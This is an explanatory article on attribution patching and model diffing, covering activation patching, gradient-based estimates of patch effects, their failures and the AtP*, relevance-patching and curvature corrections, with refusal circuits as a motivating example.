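# Attribution patching and model diffing: finding the circuits behind refusal and other trained behaviours

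## Background: circuits, activation patching and fine-tuning

Attribution patching and model diffing are two methods of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a network contributes to a particular behaviour. Model diffing compares a network before and after further training to find what the training changed.

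Refusal is a natural behaviour to study with these methods. A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers train it further to produce a fine-tuned model, such as a chat model that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. The base model would continue a harmful request like any other text, whereas the chat model refuses it. The aim is to find which parts of the network produce the refusal, and which of those parts fine-tuning added or changed.

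Fine-tuning does not always create refusal from nothing, because some base models already refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests each, and counted a completion as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the time on average and the chat models 90%. Three pairs is a small sample, and matching opening phrases is a crude way to count refusals.

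### The transformer as a graph

The models discussed here are transformers. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps using the idea of a residual stream, a vector kept at each token position. Every layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

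Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, combines their vectors using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the model sums their outputs. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

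The input to each component is a sum, so researchers can examine what each term contributes, and they draw the model as a graph for this reason. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which the nodes are the model's components, and an edge runs from one node to another if the output of the first is a direct input to the second. Researchers can choose whole layers, heads or single neurons as nodes, or any of these at a single token position. The full graph is dense because each head has an edge to almost every component in later layers through the residual stream.

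A circuit is a subset of this graph that accounts for some behaviour. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper traced one grammatical task to 26 heads, or 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

### One patch, step by step

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small is good at this: over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean gap of 3.56. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, probably because the right name there has to beat every other token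 and not just the other name.)

Activation patching needs a second prompt to compare with. In the pair that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through, the sentence above is the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt differs in one word, "Mary gave the bag to" instead of "John gave the bag to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure then takes three runs:

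1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen node with the stored clean value. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record the metric once more.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale, with LD for the logit difference:

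$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises it from −3 to −1.5. The effect is 1.5/6, or 0.25. Repeating the third run for every node shows where the behaviour comes from.

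Nanda patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching restores "Mary" only at the second mention of the giver, the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final position, where the model produces its answer, without passing through the words in between. These results locate the information but don't explain what the model computes from it, and Nanda notes that quite different algorithms could produce the same results. To find the algorithm, Wang and colleagues also patched individual paths between heads and looked at where the heads attend. In their account, one group of heads detects that a name occurs twice, a second group steers attention away from that name, and a third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

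### Choosing the pair and the metric

To process a sentence, a model has to detect many things at once, such as that the text is English, that the verb needs a recipient, and that a name comes next. If both prompts share these features, patching a node changes the metric only if that node carries information that differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation finds the nodes that track the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that process the landmark. A pair that changed both would mix the two sets, and no pair can reveal a node that responds the same way to both of its prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) goes as far as to say that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

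Patching position by position also requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes every pair whose token counts differ.

An older way of corrupting a prompt adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, which avoids the matching problem. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping in a similar word. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as word swaps did, and on the indirect-object task the two methods picked out different heads. They suspect that noise pushes the model into internal states that ordinary text never produces. Their evidence is tentative, as they acknowledge, but it is reason enough to prefer word swaps where one can construct them.

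The choice of metric matters nearly as much. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that stream, so a head's measured contribution is about the same whatever the other components do. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. However, it can be misleading when a patch merely damages the model. In the example above, a patch that wrecked the output and left the two names with equal logits would move the logit difference from −3 to 0, which scores as an effect of 0.5 even though nothing about Mary was restored. It therefore helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

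Refusal is harder to study with activation patching than the prediction of a missing name. *Weight Patching* (2026) raises two difficulties with open-ended behaviours such as instruction following: changing an instruction may change the meaning of the whole task, and a metric on one token is often too narrow. Both apply to refusal, because a harmful request and its harmless counterpart usually differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness, and a refusal can begin in many ways.

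### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether a node is sufficient to restore the behaviour. One can also put corrupted values into the clean run (noising) to test whether a node is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two methods are not symmetric.

Take three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. In one version C is active only if both A and B are (an AND). In the other, either is enough (an OR). Now patch A alone:

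| | Clean value of A in the corrupted run | Corrupted value of A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still activates C |

The same holds for B. Denoising therefore misses both inputs of the AND, and noising misses both inputs of the OR, although all these inputs belong to the circuit.

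Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the case where the inputs to C sum, which either noising or denoising can find. They propose running both and comparing the results. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND, and one found only by denoising belongs to an OR. They also observe that most work on finding circuits relies on noising, so redundant parts are the parts most likely to be missed. Wang and colleagues found such parts in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the name to the output only when the regular name movers are knocked out. The compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70% of the lost effect, so knocking out the original head still has a visible effect, though a smaller one than it would have without the backups.

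"Sufficient" also has a limited meaning here. Restoring a late node's clean value can bring back the answer even when the important computation happened upstream, because that value already reflects the computation of every earlier node that feeds it. The node is also sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts have in common, which the corrupted run still supplies.

### Sparse autoencoders

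Heads and neurons are convenient nodes, but they often make poor units of meaning, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to find better units, using a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths $f_i$, nearly all zero for any given token, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector and each $d_i$ is a learned direction. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many directions at once. A direction together with its strength is called a latent, and researchers usually guess its meaning from the texts on which it is strongest. They can use a latent as a node in the graph and patch it like a head. However, the rebuilt vector is never exact, and part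 of a behaviour may depend on the remaining error.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues training a base model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs instructions with good responses, and the model learns to predict each response token by token, as it did with ordinary text in pretraining. For harmful instructions, the paired response is a refusal. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first fits a reward model to such choices and then trains the language model to score well on it, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

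Neither kind of training normally changes the architecture. The chat model has the same layers and heads as its base model but different weights, so every node in one has a counterpart in the other, and model diffing depends on this correspondence.

It is less clear how much fine-tuning has to change the weights. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on responses alone, without the instructions, still followed instructions and rejected unsafe ones. That fits the refusal rates of base models, although "base" is a loose label. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that the developers of Qwen2 mixed instruction data and model-written text into its pretraining data, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5, one of the three models in the post. Such data can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining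 data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. In a later check, Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on a known public dataset, refused 13% of requests under a bare prompt and 100% when the prompt described a helpful, polite assistant. Comparisons between a base model and its chat version are therefore hard to interpret unless the prompt format is held fixed.

### The cost of patching everything

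Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every node it tests, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) lists as a drawback. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so by Nanda's formula, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt. Both figures are for a single pair of prompts, and a reliable result requires averaging over many pairs.

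There are even more edges to test. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs of heads in which one could feed the other. Researchers can run fewer patches by patching whole layers first and splitting up only the ones that matter, but a layer whose heads have opposing effects may then look unimportant. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the effect of each individual patch, all at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass.

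## How attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch

Attribution patching predicts the result of a patch without running it. It calculates how fast the metric would change with a small change in a node's activation, then multiplies that slope by the full change the patch would make to the activation. Nanda developed the method at Anthropic in early 2022. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

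### The formula

Take the corrupted run, keep the prompt and the weights fixed, and vary the activation $a$ of one node while the later components respond as usual. The metric is then a function of $a$ alone, $m(a)$. At the node's corrupted value, $m$ is the metric of the ordinary corrupted run. At its clean value, $m$ is the metric after an exact patch. Activation patching measures the difference between the two. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent line, approximates that difference:

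$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla m(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla m$ is the slope of the metric when only the corresponding entry of $a$ changes. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a head's output has just two entries, (1.0, 0.5) on the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.1) on the corrupted one. The patch would then change the output by (0.8, 0.4). If the gradient on the corrupted run is (1.5, −0.5), the estimated effect is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 1.2 − 0.2 = +1.0. If the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one, patching this head should raise the metric from −3 to −2, an increase of about 0.17 on the normalised scale.

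The full procedure scores every node at once:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activation of every node.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, store the activations again and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from that metric and store its gradient at every node.
4. For each node, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply by the gradient and sum.

One backward pass is enough because backpropagation computes the gradient at every intermediate activation as it applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input. Training uses these gradients only to compute the gradients of the weights, whereas attribution patching keeps them and leaves the weights unchanged. All the gradients come from the same unaltered corrupted run, so no node needs a separate run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the last step is one line of code.

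### What it saves

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. Subtracting and multiplying the stored values adds almost nothing. Activation patching the heads of GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes, so Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces the compute by a factor of 30,000. For Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron nodes, the same arithmetic gives a factor of more than 600 million.

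These factors somewhat overstate the method's advantage because, as Nanda concedes, nobody has to patch every node blindly. The advantage still grows with the number of nodes, because attribution patching takes the same amount of compute whether one scores 48 layers or every neuron in them. Both methods need to be rerun for each new pair of prompts.

### Which run supplies the gradient

Nanda's version estimates the effect of putting clean values into the corrupted run. Later papers mostly estimate the reverse, corrupted values in the clean run. Kramár and colleagues do so, as do Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The two activations swap places in the formula, and the gradient comes from the clean run:

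$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla m(a_{\text{clean}})$$

This estimate can differ from the first in more than sign, because the gradient can differ between the two runs. If the gradient on the clean run in the example above were (0.5, −0.5), the estimate would be −0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = −0.2. The same head would look important for restoring the behaviour but nearly irrelevant to maintaining it. This difference may be real, because exact patches in the two directions also test different things, or it may come from an error in one of the estimates.

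How accurate the approximation is can also depend on the direction of the patch. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that a refined version of attribution patching agreed notably less well with exact patching when they patched clean values into the corrupted run than when they did the reverse. They have no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

In either direction, the gradient should come from an ordinary run of the model, but the value patched in can also be an average over many prompts, or zero. Using zero estimates the effect of deleting the node. Nanda does this for attention weights by multiplying each weight by its gradient, which requires no second prompt. This helps when matched pairs are hard to write, but it loses the control that a pair provides. On the sentence about John and Mary, for example, it may also pick up heads that only detect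 that a name comes next.

### When scores add up

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each of those outputs enters the residual stream at the same place, where it meets the same gradient $g$. If two heads change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, then

$$(\delta_1 + \delta_2) \cdot g = \delta_1 \cdot g + \delta_2 \cdot g$$

The layer's score is therefore exactly the sum of its heads' scores. Likewise, an MLP's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. A researcher can compute the most fine-grained scores once and add them up to get scores at any coarser level.

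Scores can't be added across layers, because a head in layer 7 can act through a head in layer 8. For example, suppose a linear network has an early node A that adds its value to the residual stream and a later node B that adds half of A's value, and the metric is the total. A is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Patching A raises the metric by 1 directly and by 0.5 through B, so A's correct score is 1.5. B changes from 0 to 0.5, so its correct score is 0.5. The scores sum to 2.0, but the clean and corrupted metrics differ by only 1.5, because both scores include the 0.5 that passes through B. Kramár and colleagues make the same point by writing a node's gradient as a sum over all the paths from that node to the output, including those through later layers.

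Even within one layer, where the estimates for several nodes can be added, their sum may differ from the real effect of patching those nodes together. The AND circuit from the previous section can be written as C = A × B, with both inputs 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. On the corrupted prompt, the slope of C with respect to A is the value of B, which is 0, and the slope with respect to B is the value of A, which is also 0. Both scores are therefore 0, although patching A and B together would raise C to 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that joint patches add a term for every pair of nodes, and that the computation needed for all these terms grows with the square of the number of nodes.

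Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. This is true in the AND case, since an exact patch of A alone also has no effect. If a researcher already knows that B is one of the inputs, he suggests patching B to its clean value and rerunning the backward pass, which makes the slope with respect to A equal to 1. In other cases, however, exact patching gives the right answer and the estimate does not.

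### How well the estimates matched in GPT-2 small

Nanda compared the two methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. He scored the heads' internal parts as well as their outputs. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to. These comparisons set the attention weights, which the head uses to combine the tokens' value vectors.

| Node | Agreement with exact patching |
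|---|---|
| Head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights | Good |
| Outputs of whole attention layers, and of MLPs after the first | Good |
| First MLP | Poor |
| Whole residual stream | Poor |

Splitting the heads by position gave much the same results, and the scores recovered the broad outline of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from scatter plots for one task in one small model, and Nanda describes the project as incomplete.

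Attribution patching tends to flag the backup heads, which take over when a regular name mover fails, as important, even though exact patches show little effect. An exact patch moves these heads all the way from one state to the other, and the changes in their behaviour roughly cancel out over that full step. The metric curves considerably in between, so its slope at the starting point can be large. Nanda regards flagging these heads as partly an advantage, since they do belong to the circuit, but anyone who then checks them with single exact patches may discard them.

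*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* later compared attribution patching with exact patching in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.972. In π0.5, when the direction words in the instruction were changed, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, while exact patching found a negative one. For the other changes, the estimates tracked the exact effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones. Good agreement in one model therefore doesn't remove the need to check the estimates in another.

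### Why the relative size of the change matters

A tangent line stays close to its curve only near the point where it touches. Zhang and Wang write the error for a change $\delta$ as

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) - \delta \cdot \nabla m(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as one moves, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the change. Suppose that in the two-entry example the slope along the first entry falls by 0.5 for each unit moved, and that there is no other curvature. The error is then ½ × (−0.5) × 0.8² = −0.16, so the true effect is 0.84 and not 1.0. With a change twice as large, the estimate doubles to 2.0 while the error quadruples to −0.64.

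Whether a change counts as large depends on the rest of the residual stream. Before a component reads the stream, the model applies LayerNorm, which rescales the vector to a fixed length. Because many components write to the stream, patching one head usually changes it only slightly, and LayerNorm is almost linear for such small changes. But patching the whole stream can replace it with a vector that points in a quite different direction.

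A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the corrupted stream is (1, 0) and normalisation scales every vector to length 1. A small patch that adds (0, 0.1) gives (0.995, 0.0995) after normalisation, and the linear estimate is very close at (1, 0.1). Replacing the whole stream with the clean value (0, 1) gives (0, 1), but the linear estimate is (1, 1). The slope along the stream's own direction is zero because normalisation undoes small changes in length, so the estimate misses the first coordinate's drop from 1 to 0. If the metric is that coordinate, the exact effect is −1 and the estimated effect is 0.

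Nanda expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the last layer, since little computation remains after that point. He attributes its failure there to normalisation, and suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues analysed the geometry of this fix in a simplified model that only normalises. They found that it helps when the original and patched vectors have similar lengths but point in quite different directions, as whole residual streams might, and mostly hurts when the vectors are close together. They did not test the fix on a language model.

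The approximation probably fails at the first MLP for a different reason. Nanda believes that in GPT-2 small this layer works largely as an extension of the token embedding, which later layers use to identify the word. The model has only about 50,000 possible tokens, and a point halfway between "John" and "Mary" corresponds to none of them, so there is little reason to expect the metric to change linearly between the two.

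The estimate also tends to be less accurate when the patched activation is further from the metric, because each nonlinear step between them can add curvature. Nanda expects the estimates to be best near the end of a circuit and worst at the embeddings. A researcher can shorten the distance by choosing an internal quantity as the metric, such as the activation of a neuron whose role is already clear, and working backwards from there.

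The exact definition of a node can also affect the accuracy of the estimate. One can patch a neuron before or after its nonlinear function, and an exact patch gives the same result both ways. Kramár and colleagues use the value after the function because this leaves one fewer nonlinearity for the gradient to approximate.

### Why some metrics fail

The metric also has to have a useful slope at the starting point. The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, does not have one there, although it seems a reasonable way to measure how far a patch moves the model's next-token probabilities from their original values. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" recommended this metric for ACDC, an earlier automated method that tests edges with exact patches.

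Syed and colleagues explain why attribution patching cannot use the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models' outputs as its metric. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same, as they are before any patch. The metric therefore starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. Attribution patching multiplies each change in activation by this gradient, so every node in the network gets a score of zero.

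Suppose the unpatched model gives "John" and "Mary" a probability of 50% each. A patch that moves them to 60% and 40% produces a KL divergence of about 0.02, and so does a patch that moves them to 40% and 60%. Running either patch would reveal this effect, but attribution patching estimates it as zero because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at 50%. Syed and colleagues therefore use metrics specific to each task, such as the logit difference. The problem arises when the KL divergence is measured from the run's own output. A KL divergence from the output on the other prompt does not normally start at its minimum, so its gradient is normally nonzero.

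Nanda recommends the logit difference as the metric when the task is a choice between two answers, and the logit or log probability of the correct token otherwise. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference may suit attribution patching particularly well because it is linear in the final logits, but that it depends on which wrong answer one picks. They used the log probability of the correct token, and their results on the indirect-object task did not seem sensitive to the choice of metric.

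### Rank first, then verify

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. In practice, researchers rank all nodes by the absolute value of their scores and then run exact patches on the highest-ranked ones. When averaging over several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues first take the absolute value for each pair, because a node that helps on some pairs and hurts on others would otherwise average out near zero and rank low. The averaged score no longer shows the direction of the effect, but exact patches can.

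Kramár and colleagues tested this procedure on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters by counting how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, including patching nodes exactly in random order, patching random subsets of nodes, and patching whole blocks and then splitting them up. It did only somewhat worse when they replaced carefully matched prompts with a pair of unrelated text passages. Because the test only measures how well the method ranks nodes, it doesn't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. They recommend the method mainly for small nodes such as heads and neurons, since whole layers are often few enough to patch exactly.

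Exactly measuring the nodes at the top of the ranking works less well when the goal is an accurate effect for every node. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call this method a strong baseline but note that a large effect does not imply a large error. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so those are worth measuring exactly, whatever their rank.

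Giving an important node a score near zero is a more serious mistake than giving an unimportant node a high score. The exact patch takes one forward pass and reveals that a high score was wrong, but nobody tests a node that is far down the list. Saturated nonlinearities and effects that cancel each other are two common causes of these misses.

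## Where the estimate goes wrong and how it is corrected

### Saturated attention weights

An attention head compares a query with each token's key to get one score per token, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When only one score changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. On the flat parts the weight is saturated, meaning it barely responds to small changes in the score.

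Suppose the attention score is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The attention weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.020 for this change of −8. If each unit of attention weight adds 2 to the metric, patching the query lowers the metric by about 1.76, but attribution patching estimates 0.04 and ranks the query among the nodes with no effect.

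Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks for the country of a city. The nodes that attribution patching ranked far too low were often queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a great deal. Their remedy, the query-key fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. With $w_k$ for the weight on token $k$, the estimate for a query is

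$$\sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{patched}} - w_k^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial w_k}$$

In the example, the fix multiplies the true change of −0.878 by 2, which gives the correct −1.76 as long as the rest of the network is roughly linear.

Queries are easy to handle, because one can combine the corrupted run's queries with the clean run's keys and apply the softmax again. Keys are harder because each one affects the attention of every later token, and recomputing all the weights for each key would take compute that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that a change in one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions. If three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a patch lowers the first to 0.1, the other two must share the remaining 0.9 in the ratio 2:1, so they become 0.6 and 0.3. With this shortcut, the fix for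 all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

A node can affect the metric directly, by adding to the final residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate of that effect becomes −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the node look a tenth as important as it is.

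GradDrop, also from Kramár and colleagues, disrupts the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it treats the output of one layer as a constant, so that no gradient flows back through that layer and any effect that depends on it disappears from the estimate. For a model with $L$ layers, the score is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla m^{(\ell)}(a_{\text{clean}})\right|$$

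where $\nabla m^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient with layer $\ell$ held constant. The sum has $L$ terms but the divisor is $L-1$, because the term for the node's own layer is always zero.

If the whole indirect effect of −0.90 passes through one later layer of a 12-layer model, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves the faulty estimate of 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10. It equals the true effect only by coincidence, since the same node in a 24-layer model would score 0.05. GradDrop is meant to move such nodes up the ranking so that someone tests them, and it does not measure their effects.

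The extra compute for each pair of prompts is $L$ backward passes, where $L$ is the number of layers, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. A model with 36 layers needs 36 extra backward passes, or about 18 with reuse, and no extra forward passes.

To check whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranks GradDrop corrected most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among nodes that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects cannot have cancelled there, although two indirect paths might have cancelled each other.

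### The experiments on Pythia

AtP\* is Kramár and colleagues' name for the combination of the query-key fix and GradDrop. They tested it the same way as plain attribution patching, by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. They tested the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads separately from individual MLP neurons, in both cases at each token position.

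For single pairs of prompts, AtP\* improved on plain attribution patching, which had already beaten the other methods. On the city prompt, most of the gain for attention nodes came from the query-key fix. A search for only 90% of the top nodes showed that AtP\* still ranked a small minority of them too low. A few badly ranked nodes can account for much of the computation needed to find every top node, because the search has to continue until it reaches the last one.

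GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, such as 120 versions of the indirect-object task. Whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the particular prompts, so a node whose effects cancel on one pair can still score highly on others. The researchers therefore recommend AtP\*, which combines GradDrop with the query-key fix, for a single pair. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the query-key fix alone for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

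Any ranking can miss important nodes, so they also provide a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked nodes, patch random subsets of the rest, and record each subset's effect. For each node, they then compare the average effect of the subsets that contained it with the average of those that did not. A t-test on this difference gives an upper bound on the node's true effect, and the largest of these bounds applies to all the remaining nodes. The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no node outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than this". In one of their two examples, the bound fell to the effect size of the largest missed node fairly early. In the other, where no large node was missing, it kept falling as they sampled more subsets.

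The check assumes that the effect of patching a subset of nodes is close to the sum of the effects of patching each node separately. Kramár and colleagues show that interactions between pairs of nodes bias the result in proportion to the chance of including each node. Smaller subsets reduce this bias, but they make the estimate for any single node noisier because each node appears in fewer of them.

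### Replacing the gradient with relevance

The query-key fix and GradDrop keep the gradient and repair particular failures, whereas *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient. Its method, relevance patching, still multiplies the change in each activation by a coefficient, but takes the coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's output. That technique works backwards from the metric, dividing each component's share of the metric among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The rules for each type of layer are designed to keep the total constant from one layer to the next.

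In a transformer, most of the rules treat part of a computation as a constant during the backward pass. The rule for LayerNorm freezes the rescaling factor, as Nanda suggested for attribution patching. Many MLPs use the GELU function, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The rule for GELU freezes $\Phi(x)$, so the coefficient is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve instead of the gradient, which is the slope of the tangent.

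At $x = 2$, the relevance coefficient is 0.977 and the gradient is 1.085. Patching $x$ from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1.95. The relevance estimate matches this exactly, while the gradient estimate is −2.17. Patching $x$ from 2 to 1 changes the output by −1.11, and here the gradient estimate of −1.09 is closer than the relevance estimate of −0.98. The advantage of relevance patching therefore depends on which errors dominate across a whole network, which has to be determined by experiment.

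Another rule corrects the attributions when a component multiplies two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives 12 for each, and the total of 24 is twice the actual product. The rule halves both attributions so that they sum to 12.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. Relevance patching agreed better with the exact results across the models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with exact patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Both methods use two forward passes and one backward pass.

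These nodes are among those where attribution patching does worst, so the improvement is useful, but the evidence on agreement with exact patches covers only one task. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee correct effect sizes, because it would be just as high if every estimate were half the true value. Another drawback is that the rule for attention freezes the attention weights, so a node that works only by changing where a later head attends gets an estimate of zero. In GPT-2 small, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name work this way, and the query-key fix was designed to recover this kind of effect.

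### Adding the curvature

The linear estimate ignores curvature, and Zhang and Wang correct it by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only its product with the change $\delta$:

1. Compute the gradient of the metric as usual, but keep the record of how it was calculated.
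2. Take the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product with $\delta$, halve it and add it to the original estimate.

In the two-entry example from the previous section, the change was (0.8, 0.4), the estimate was 1.0, and the slope along the first entry fell by 0.5 per unit. So $H\delta$ is (−0.4, 0), the correction is ½ × 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.16, and the corrected estimate is 0.84, which is the true value. On Pythia-410M, the measured running time of the corrected method was about 2.8 times that of attribution patching.

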